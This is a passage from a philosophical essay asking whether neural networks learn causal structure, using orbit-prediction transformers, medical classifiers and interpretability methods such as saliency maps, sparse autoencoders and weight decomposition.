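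| Context length | Force | Geometry of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's activity, and with two, the force could be read. Between those lengths, each increase made the network more Keplerian and less Newtonian. The probes left very different shares of the variation unexplained, about 10 per cent against 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. But a probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the network, not that the network uses it to make predictions.

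The context length is part of the architecture because it determines which earlier positions attention can reach. The noise and the amount of data are part of the training procedure. Replacing the bins with numbers changes both the architecture and the training procedure, since it requires different first and last layers and a different loss.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Kepler's method being less sensitive to noise, since it uses many positions instead of two. Anyone choosing the context length by held-out test score would therefore have picked the Keplerian network. As with the surgical ink on skin lesions, the problem goes beyond underspecification, because the test favors the network that did not learn the underlying law.

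The experiment also favoured short contexts because it was simpler than the original. Every star had the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the rest of the orbit. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. A network limited to two positions would have failed on that data, because two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not how sharply its path bends. Working out how strongly the star pulls takes at least three.

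In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) defends the Keplerian network as a valid model of the world, arguing that people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations and that several theories can fit the same observations equally well. This is a good defence if the purpose is to predict undisturbed orbits, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen after a collision.

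### Further tests in 2026

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) objects to the inductive-bias probe. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can damage physical knowledge the network already had, and an apparent failure to learn physics may come from the measurement. The paper recommends leaving the network unchanged and reading physical quantities from its activity with a linear formula. The objection is serious when the probe is used as evidence of what a network contains, but less so when the question is how the network will perform after it is adapted to a new task. It also doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' finding about the blurred map of space, because they did no fine-tuning to obtain it.

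A later study makes it less likely that fine-tuning explains the poor forces. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 systems of one planet and one star. These models were about the same size as the original and also had 7,000 bins and a long context. In four variants left unchanged after training, a linear readout predicted a planet's acceleration hardly better than assuming it was zero, with errors of about 0.99 on a scale where that assumption scores 1.

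They then fine-tuned their networks on a few true forces and measured how well the predicted direction matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The plain network averaged 0.34 over 16 test orbits. Giving positions relative to the star raised this to 0.37. It rose to 0.54 when they also added a loss term for predicting how the network's representation of a planet changes from one moment to the next. But including the true force as an extra target during the original training lowered the average to 0.28. Supplying the right quantity during training was evidently not enough to make the network use it in later predictions.

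All these averages come from a single random seed. Over five seeds, the plain network's error in forecasting positions ranged from 0.08 to 2.97, and the force comparison used the worst of these. Other seeds might well rank the methods differently. Adding a training target based on angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the average forecasting error from 0.86 to 0.14. But a comparison target that does not stay constant did better on two of the five seeds, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the physics.

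Christou and colleagues ran one experiment that is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. They added a second planet to simulations in which planets do not attract each other, so the first planet's orbit stayed exactly the same. Yet the plain network's error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to 197. For the network with relative positions, it rose from 0.7 to 5.0, about the same as assuming that the planet stands still. The networks had only received one planet at a time, so an input with two was unfamiliar. Even so, the second planet would not have affected the forecasts of a network that computed the force from the star alone.

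There is little evidence on context length from outside planetary motion. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested a transformer on the logistic map, a one-line formula that can produce chaotic sequences. The transformer's sequences repeated with the right period in 73.7 per cent of cases when its context was the last four values, and in 24.5 per cent when its context was 255 values. But a context of 255 values is far longer than the training sequences, and the paper warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of a long context.

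### Building part of the physics in

A neural network had already led researchers to Newton's law of gravitation some years earlier, with much more help. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used the recorded motions of 31 real bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their relative position and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector that acts as the force on the first body. The second body gets the same vector with the opposite sign, which builds in Newton's third law. The model then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration, which builds in Newton's second law. Training only has to find the force and the adjustable numbers, which serve as masses.

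After training the model on 30 years of data, the researchers applied symbolic regression to its small network and recovered a force proportional to M₁M₂/r². The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with this formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. Some masses stayed uncertain, such as that of Venus, which has no moon and so has little influence on any other body in the data. Ten random seeds gave somewhat different masses, and some runs got stuck at poor solutions. The researchers could recognise these runs by their high validation loss and restart them. This was probably possible because the built-in physics left few wrong solutions that still predicted well.

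Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes this result as "explanation in, explanation out", meaning that scientists can say the network contains the explanation only because they used explanatory knowledge to build it. Lemos and colleagues largely agree, and write that they could not have recovered the law without the assumptions they built in. They also chose coordinates that suited the problem, and randomly rotated the solar system during training so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

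The phrase is a little unfair, because the result contains more than the researchers built in. Nothing in the design required the force to fall with the square of the distance, or to be proportional to both masses. Beisbart also calls the result a significant achievement. But because of the built-in laws, the researchers knew before training which part of the network stood for the force. Nobody knows in advance where a force would be in an ordinary transformer, or whether it would be there at all.

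Liu and colleagues put in much less. The summary of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes their assumptions as general principles that contain little direct knowledge of the law. That is true of the smooth treatment of space and the noise, but less true of the context length. They chose two positions because Newton's law is a second-order differential equation, in which the current position and velocity determine what happens next. Many other laws have the same form, so this choice leaves the force itself open, but it still draws on knowledge of the law.

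### When nobody knows the law

Every test in this case relied on knowing the answer beforehand. The inductive-bias probe needs a theory that specifies the state, and a linear probe for force requires a researcher to think of looking for force. Both groups list this as a limitation. A researcher who didn't know Newton's laws might have trained networks with several context lengths, found that they all predicted well and that those with the longest contexts predicted best, and had no reason to examine the network with a context length of two.

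A short context works when the latest observations contain everything that determines what happens next, but it is not a safe default. If something important is missing from them, earlier observations may carry information about it. For example, a planet's earlier path carries information about the mass of its star. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on a record of one variable from one physical system and could then forecast other systems. It used runs of successive values to make up for the variables missing from the record, and then identified long-lasting patterns of behaviour. This method is neither Kepler's nor Newton's, and it would be impossible with only two values.

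Someone building a model to predict kidney injury faces the same kind of choice about how much of a patient's record to use, but has no law to guide it. A short record might leave out an old illness that still affects the kidneys, while a long one gives the network more opportunity to pick up the hospital's routines, which D'Amour and colleagues found their models using.

Liu suggests training on a wider range of tasks. Fitting ellipses works for a planet but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both, so a network that had to predict both would be more likely to learn the forces. More varied data can rule out a wrong method even if nobody knows the right one, so it is the most promising option for a field without an established theory. However, it cannot show that the remaining method is correct. Liu gives the example of ½mv², the formula for the energy of a moving body, which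 is extremely accurate at ordinary speeds but fails near the speed of light. No amount of data from ordinary speeds would have revealed the error.

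## Does ignorance of the learned algorithm bar us from assuming that a model captures causes?

Researchers could check the orbit networks because physicists already knew the law. Most people who use a neural network have no such law to check it against, and they don't know the learned algorithm either. The evidence so far suggests an argument that they may not assume their network captures causes:

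1. Many different learned algorithms fit the same data about equally well.
2. Training settles on one of them, partly by chance.
3. Only some of them match the causal structure of what the network predicts.
4. Success at prediction does not show whether a network has learned one that matches.
5. So without knowing the learned algorithm, or having other evidence that discriminates, we may not assume a match.

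### Which parts are empirical and which philosophical

The claim that many algorithms fit the same data is empirical, and the copies of BERT and the orbit networks support it well. The role of chance is also an empirical matter, and its size varies a lot from case to case. But the argument doesn't need chance. Every pneumonia model that fit the hospitals' records well would have contained the asthma error, so a training procedure that always returned the same algorithm could always return a wrong one. Chance also means that a finding about one trained network may not hold for the next, even if the engineers changed only the seed.

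The claim that only some algorithms match the world depends partly on what counts as a match. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps cannot both match it step by step, but both may rely on the right variables.

The claim about prediction is partly a matter of logic, since two networks that give the same answers on a test get the same score. How often real networks continue to match in this way is an empirical question. The final step is philosophical and relies on the principle that if two hypotheses make a result equally likely, the result gives no reason to prefer either.

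Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a network has learned the causes, a 30 per cent chance that it has learned a shortcut that works just as well on data of this kind, and a 50 per cent chance that it has learned neither and will fail the held-out test. If the network passes, the third possibility is ruled out and the probabilities of the first two double, to 40 and 60 per cent. More held-out tests on the same kind of data would not change these probabilities, because a network that had learned the shortcut would pass them too.

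A different kind of test can give stronger evidence. If a network that had learned the causes would pass it 90 per cent of the time and one that had learned the shortcut only 10 per cent, a pass raises the probability that the network learned the causes from 40 per cent to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86 per cent, without the researcher looking inside the network. The conclusion therefore has to allow for "other evidence that discriminates". A stricter version of the argument would drop that clause and accept only knowledge of the algorithm.

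### The case for transparency

Creel gives two reasons why scientists need transparency. One is that, on a leading view, explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, which consists of its parts and how they interact. Someone who can see only a system's inputs and outputs cannot identify its parts.

The other reason is to detect artefacts, results that a system's designers did not expect or want. Scientists need to be able to inspect the process of a large computation because they often have no other way to verify it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, considered using deep learning to help decide which particle collisions to keep. Their system discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions it detects each second. If a network discarded the wrong ones, the physicists could not go back to them.

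The argument about artefacts is convincing, and the pneumonia project illustrates it well, since researchers found the asthma error in a model they could read. The argument about explanation has a gap. A mechanistic explanation of pneumonia refers to things like lungs and bacteria, but looking inside a transparent network would show us parts of the network. Seeing those parts helps explain the disease only if they correspond to something in the disease.

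Creel gives the example of a model of elections, published by Ray Fair in 1978, which suggests that the party in power will win again if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists do not find it satisfying without an account of the processes behind it, and Creel concludes that without those causal connections "the model remains opaque". Yet anyone can understand the rule that a strong economy favours the party in power, and the missing knowledge is about voters.

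### Is the real obstacle the link to the world?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand a phenomenon. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to it, rather than the model's opacity.

Her simplest example is the factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program computes it by keeping a running product as it counts. Another puts off each multiplication until it has worked out the factorial of the next smaller number. A scientist whose climate model uses factorials does not need to know which method the computer uses.

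Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a board and two kinds of coins. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model gives a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild individual preferences could segregate a city even without institutional racism. It becomes a how-actually explanation only with evidence that real people move for this reason. Some limited evidence of that kind appeared in the early 1990s, many years after the model, without anyone needing to learn more about the algorithm.

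Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. Its developers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, and it was 15 per cent more accurate than earlier methods. But it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing does little to predict who has it. For other diseases, the network may therefore be partly tracking doctors' decisions to order a test. Sullivan's remedy is more evidence about the diseases, for example from clinical trials and long-term studies.

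Sullivan also compares deep patient with two image classifiers that are just as opaque. One recognises melanoma, and doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. The other predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it distinguished them 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. In Sullivan's view, doctors can gain understanding from the melanoma classifier, but we learn nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the other.

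The comparison shows that the link matters, but it leaves open whether opacity matters too. Similarly, three plants in equally poor light will grow differently if they get different amounts of water, but all three might still grow better with more light. Sullivan accepts that understanding is very limited when people know only a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks people know more than this about neural networks, because developers know how they trained them and can check roughly which parts of an input matter.

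### Why the link depends on the model

Räz and Beisbart reject this view, partly because Sullivan's examples do not provide how-actually explanations, a point Beisbart repeats in the later paper. Deep Patient may predict that someone will develop schizophrenia, but nobody learns why without a closer look at the model.

The comparison with factorials is also weaker than it looks. We can safely ignore how a program computes factorials because the definition of a factorial fixes the right answer for every number. No definition does this for a network that predicts disease, or even for one that reads handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Schelling's model is a poor comparison too, because Schelling chose its rules. Users of a neural network do not know its rules, which is a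 more serious kind of ignorance than not knowing how a computer carries them out.

The melanoma example shows why the link and the model are hard to separate. Medical knowledge about moles supports a network that judges by the mole, but not one that judges by surgical ink, as the skin lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues mention did. Both networks could receive the same photographs and get the same score, so deciding whether the medical knowledge applies to a particular network requires evidence about what that network relies on, as well as evidence about skin cancer. Getting that evidence might not require knowing the whole algorithm, since testing the network on some photographs with the ink removed might be enough.

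Not knowing how a network learns is different from not knowing what it has learned. According to Beisbart, Boge argues that the second kind of ignorance impairs understanding because the network's variables and parameters have no content about the thing it models. In a physicist's model of a mass on a spring, one parameter stands for friction, so the physicist can ask what would happen if there were less of it. Nobody assigns such a meaning to a weight in a neural network. Boge suggests that scientists could gain understanding by working out what a network represents and connecting that to a mechanism. Beisbart adds that the network must also use what it represents to make its predictions. This matters because a probe could read the force from the orbit networks' activity without showing that the force played any part in their predictions.

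### Could a network contain an explanation that nobody can see?

According to Beisbart, scientists would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and good reasons to accept it, to understand why something happens from a network that predicts it. They would also need to be able to use the explanation, for example to infer what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different.

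His main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers built in almost no knowledge of meteorology. A forecast from such a network can be written as a short argument:

- The atmosphere is now in state x.
- The atmosphere changes in the way that the network's function f describes.
- So the atmosphere will be in state f(x).

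The second line mentions no law, cause or mechanism. It might break down into steps that correspond to the laws of fluid motion, or into thousands of correlations, and users cannot tell which. Conventional weather programs are also too complex for anyone to follow in detail, but meteorologists know the programs contain the equations of fluid motion because programmers put them there.

A network may therefore contain an explanation that its users do not have. Beisbart compares them to people who trust that Berta knows where the party is. Their trust may be well founded, but they still do not know where the party is themselves.

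This problem involves more than link uncertainty. Strong evidence that a network tracks correlations in the atmosphere makes the link good in one sense, but it can still be unclear whether the network contains any explanation at all. If it contains a possible explanation, we also have to ask whether that explanation is the actual one.

Beisbart accepts that success over an extremely broad range of cases might change this verdict, because it would be surprising if a network did so well without tracking real laws or causes. He thinks present networks are too narrow for this inference. That is true of weather networks but less obviously true of general-purpose language models. But broad success is good evidence only if the range includes cases in which a shortcut would fail, and this matters more than the number of topics or examples. Vafa and colleagues, for example, trained their network on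 ten million varied solar systems, and it predicted orbits very well without learning Newton's force law.

Researchers can sometimes use a model to learn about causes without looking inside it. Beisbart describes a study by Knüsel and Baumberger of a model (not a neural network, though one could have been used) trained on global temperatures and the factors that change the Earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the human contribution was included. This supports the conclusion that human activity caused at least part of the warming, but only if the model has the relevant correlations right and no other cause changes along with the human contribution. Researchers have to establish both conditions from other knowledge, but they do not need to know the model's algorithm.

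Whether a machine could itself have practical understanding is a separate question, for which Beisbart refers to work by Tamir and Shech. Even if a machine could, that would not help here, because the people who use it would not automatically share its understanding.

### When a network only suggests a hypothesis

Duede argues that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network only to get ideas. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they support it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, the reliability of dreams doesn't matter as long as experiments confirm the idea.

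Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the string. Some invariants are geometric, and others, such as a whole number called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians thought the two kinds might be connected but didn't know precisely how. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They then measured how much each input affected the network's error and found that three stood out.

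From these three, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that violated their first guess, revised it, and proved this theorem:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, and vol(K) is the volume of a curved space associated with the knot. inj(K) roughly measures how narrow that space gets. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope, and the limit depends on the shape of the space. If inj(K) is half as large, the limit is eight times as large.

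The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be just as good if the network had been right by luck. The mathematicians did measure the effect of each input, which might count as looking inside the network, but Duede replies that this only saved time, because they could have found the same three inputs by testing different combinations.

Mathematics is an especially favourable case because a proof settles the question. Duede's second example, predicting earthquake aftershocks, is closer to a causal problem. A network scored 0.85 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. But if the network had learned a shortcut, these quantities might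 match its predictions and still have nothing to do with what causes aftershocks. A new theory based on them therefore needs support from physics and from observed earthquakes, as Duede accepts.

This is a good defence of using opaque networks in research, but it does not refute the argument about causes. The theorem is about knots and does not show that the network had learned it. Similarly, a clinical trial might confirm that a treatment works without showing that the network that suggested it had learned why. A doctor who keeps using the network to make decisions still needs evidence about the network.

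Duede agrees that outputs treated as findings need justification, and holds that at present only transparency can provide it. That is too strict, because a well-chosen test can give good evidence about what a network has learned without revealing its algorithm, as the 86 per cent example shows.

### Would transparency be enough?

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even working out a network's algorithm would not entitle researchers to any claim about how the world works. Scientists often train a network, explain its predictions, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. They check that the network is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the network correctly. But neither check compares the network's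 structure with that of the phenomenon. This remains true however reliable the network is, and even if the explanation describes every circuit in it.

In one example, networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. An explanation method showed that they relied partly on the markers that radiographers use to label the left and right sides of the body. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanation presented the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. To tell the two apart, researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

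Creel describes a milder case. Google researchers found that a network's pictures of dumbbells included the arms lifting them, and they treated the arms as a mistake. They based that judgement on their own idea of what a dumbbell is, and they could not have checked it by examining the network.

A shortcut could also hold in every hospital researchers can test. Oh and Jin imagine that sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones for X-rays. A network that relied on position would then give the same answers in every hospital as one that relied on the lungs. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They would have to create that case deliberately or find a ward where every patient has to be X-rayed in the same position.

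Finally, they consider a network that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. It might still reach its answers by steps that differ from the world's. A scientist with a perfectly reliable network and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would have the same evidence whether or not the steps matched. If she believed that they matched, she could be right only by luck.

That is correct for claims about steps, but some causal claims require less. By Woodward's definition, a network that correctly predicts the result of every intervention on X is right about whether X is a cause, whatever steps it uses. For example, pneumonia models with and without a step for treatment can agree about the effect of asthma as long as doctors don't change how they treat patients. So the right tests can establish that a model relies on causes even when they don't show which steps it uses. Oh and Jin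 can accept this, because they count interventions on the phenomenon among the outside evidence that a causal claim needs.

Sullivan's later work makes a similar concession. According to Oh and Jin, she argued in 2024 that machine-learning models often rely on relationships very unlike those in the world, but can still be useful if scientists have an "interpretative function" that translates facts about the model into claims about the world. She also argued that an idealised explanation can be valuable even if it is false in some respects. This is a reasonable defence of opaque models, but it no longer assumes that they match any causal structure. Oh and Jin point out that the justification for the translation must come from outside the model.

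### Transparent models that get the causes wrong

Research on concept bottleneck models supports the same conclusion. These models first estimate a set of concepts that people can understand, such as whether a patient smokes or has a cough, and then use those concepts to predict the outcome. If X is the input, V the concepts and Y the outcome, then

P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) × P(V | X).

The first factor on the right is the step from the concepts to the prediction, and the second is the step from the input to the concepts. Users can see which concepts raised a patient's predicted risk. But De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model that attributes lung cancer to both smoking and a cough could give the false impression that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. The cough may still help predict cancer,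 for example because some smokers do not admit that they smoke.

De Felice and colleagues call a model causally reliable if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms of the phenomenon. This differs from causal transparency, which is whether people can see how the model reaches its decisions. Neither property implies the other, so a model nobody can read may still be right about causes. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) treats causal reliability and opacity as separate but closely connected issues.

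But both papers go too far when they state as a general fact that deep networks do not capture causal mechanisms. Not knowing what a network has learned doesn't justify assuming either that it has found the causes or that it has missed them. Liu and colleagues trained a network only to predict positions and let it use just two past positions, yet the force could be read almost perfectly from its activity.

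To make a model causally reliable, De Felice and colleagues arrange its concepts in a graph of causes and effects and have the model predict each concept from its direct causes. Their software searches for a graph that fits the data. The data usually don't determine the direction of every arrow, so the software then queries a language model with access to background documents, repeating each question ten times and using the most common answer. They report that the resulting models are more consistent with real causal mechanisms than standard networks, and about as accurate. But much of this causal knowledge comes from the documents and the language model, and if an arrow in the graph is wrong, the model built on it will be wrong too.

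Oh and Jin argue that in models of this kind, a causal constraint is a claim about the world that researchers supply when they design the model. The constraint also works only at the level of detail it specifies. For example, a model that has to predict cancer from smoking cannot use coughing instead, but it might still identify smokers by a shortcut, such as which clinic they attended.

### The version that survives

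The strict version of the argument, which accepts only knowledge of the learned algorithm as evidence, is wrong. Other evidence can show that a network relies on a cause, and scientists can often establish a causal claim without settling what the network has learned. Knowing how a network works is also not enough to establish a causal claim, because the world may work differently.

The original version, which allows for other evidence, still holds. Under it, anyone who claims that a network captures causes must give a reason that would not apply equally well to a network that uses a shortcut. Accuracy on held-out data is not such a reason. Expert knowledge of the subject can count only if there is also evidence that the network relies on the features the experts have in mind.

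How much users need to know about the network depends on what they claim. If they claim only that it relies on causes, they need to know which features affect its answers and whether those features affect the outcome in the world. They may be able to find out both without knowing the learned algorithm. If they claim that the network's internal steps match a causal process, they need to know those steps, at least at the level of detail they claim matches. Sometimes they know this from the design, as Lemos and colleagues did when they built two of Newton's laws into their network. Otherwise, they can't assume that the steps match without knowing the learned algorithm.

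## Can interpretability methods reveal which algorithm a network has learned?

Interpretability researchers try to work out the learned algorithm from the trained network. They have recovered nearly complete algorithms for a few tiny networks, such as the clock and pizza networks that add numbers. For larger networks they have partial accounts, and it is often hard to tell whether they are right.

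### Which parts of an input matter?

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that affect the network's answer, usually as bright areas on a photograph. The basic kind is a gradient, which measures how fast the score for an answer would change if each pixel changed very slightly. For a model of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it would distinguish two models that fit the same data with weights (1.1, −0.1) and (0, 1).

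In a neural network, the gradient usually varies from input to input. Suppose a skin lesion classifier outputs the score m + max(0, s − 0.5), where m measures how suspicious the mole looks and s is the amount of surgical ink. The gradient for ink is 0 in a photograph without ink, because slightly increasing s doesn't change the score, but it is 1 in a photograph with s = 0.8. Someone who looked only at saliency maps of ink-free photographs would conclude that the classifier ignores ink. This weakens Sullivan's argument that developers can learn enough about a network from indirect checks such as saliency maps. A map can expose a shortcut, but a map that shows none is evidence only about that input and very similar ones.

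Some maps are not even good evidence about that one input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of the methods that produce these maps. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. The second trains a new network on the same examples with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

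Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a network. Two other methods multiply the gradient by the input, so a viewer could still make out the bird from the input photograph after randomisation, even though the signs in the maps were scrambled.

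*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of such a test depends on the task. It used pictures made to contain two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. Here guided backpropagation passed too, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because the photographs contained little to highlight except one object. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown. Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it describes the network correctly.

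### Does the same network always yield the same features?

Saliency maps skip everything between input and output. To describe what happens in between, researchers could look at single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way around this problem. They work as follows:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer at each word.
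2. Train a second, much simpler network on these records. Its first half, the encoder, turns each record into a far longer list of numbers and sets all but a few of them, say the 64 largest, to zero.
3. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed pattern of activity for each place in the list. It multiplies each pattern by its number and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves so that the sum is as close as possible to the original record.
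4. Treat each place in the list as a feature, and describe it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Some researchers hoped that this would produce a complete list of the features a network uses, which they could then check for dangerous ones. But the records may fit more than one list. For the network whose two neurons store the shape and colour of four pictures, one autoencoder could have the features "square", "circle", "red" and "blue", and rebuild each picture's activity from two of them. Another could have one feature for each picture, such as "red square". Both would have four features and rebuild the activity without error.

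An autoencoder is a trained network with a random seed, so researchers can test how much its features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the two features' patterns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 features on a small Pythia model and 30 per cent of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

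These experiments varied only the autoencoder's random seed and kept the language model fixed, so they don't measure how much two training runs of a language model differ. When researchers compare two language models by their autoencoder features, some of the disagreement would appear even if the models were identical.

Many of the features found by only one of the two autoencoders made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Among nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

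Later work shows that agreement depends heavily on the number of features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3 per cent of the features matched. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained autoencoders of three sizes on a Gemini model that turns texts into lists of 3,072 numbers:

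| Features in the autoencoder | Share that match across seeds | Number that match |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

The largest autoencoder could also use 64 features at a time instead of 32. Paulo and Belrose found that this change lowers agreement too, so size may not explain the whole drop in agreement. Although the share of matching features falls, their number rises almost fortyfold.

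Peng and colleagues are more hopeful than Paulo and Belrose. They assume that each of the model's representations is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and prove that under certain conditions larger autoencoders recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. Describing ten shapes and ten colours separately takes 20 features, while describing every combination takes 100, so an autoencoder with limited room does better with the separate ones. As the theory predicts, about 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had a match in every larger one they trained. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. This is good evidence that many features aren't just accidents of the autoencoder, but it doesn't establish that all the model's representations are sums of atomic features.

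In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied features that do not reappear consistently across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These unstable features mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

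Taken together, the unstable features covered nearly the same set of directions in every run, so they were not pure noise. The autoencoders only divided up those directions differently, as two maps can cover the same land with different grids. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion words and word fragments, so more training did not solve the problem. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the network's activity less accurately.

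Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a check similar to the one for saliency maps. Few features were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score highly. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything corresponding to it.

### Taking the weights apart

Even a perfect list of features would describe only what a network represents at each stage, not how its weights turn one stage's representation into the next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model (four layers, 67 million weights) into simple parts. Each part reads one pattern from a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output, and the parts in a layer add up approximately to the original weights.

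Many ways of splitting the weights satisfy this description, so the researchers also required that only a few parts be necessary for any given text, and that removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Testing only the removal of all the others at once isn't enough, because two parts that both matter might cancel each other out and look unnecessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

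The result had 9,972 active parts, and the model needs about 205 of them at any position in a text. Many of the parts have a clear role, and the researchers traced how they work together to close brackets and choose between words like "his" and "her". The researchers also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

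The account is incomplete. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The decomposition has a loss of 2.72 with all its parts but 2.94 with only the necessary ones, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The parts labelled unnecessary therefore contribute something. The decomposition also withstood a short search for damaging combinations but failed under a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable, but they leave open how much a faithful account should have. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 67 million weights.

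### Testing an account by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a method for testing an account of a network's algorithm. It checks the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

A network might receive four letters and answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. According to one account, the network checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results. For AABC, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". For DEFF, the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the answer is also "no".

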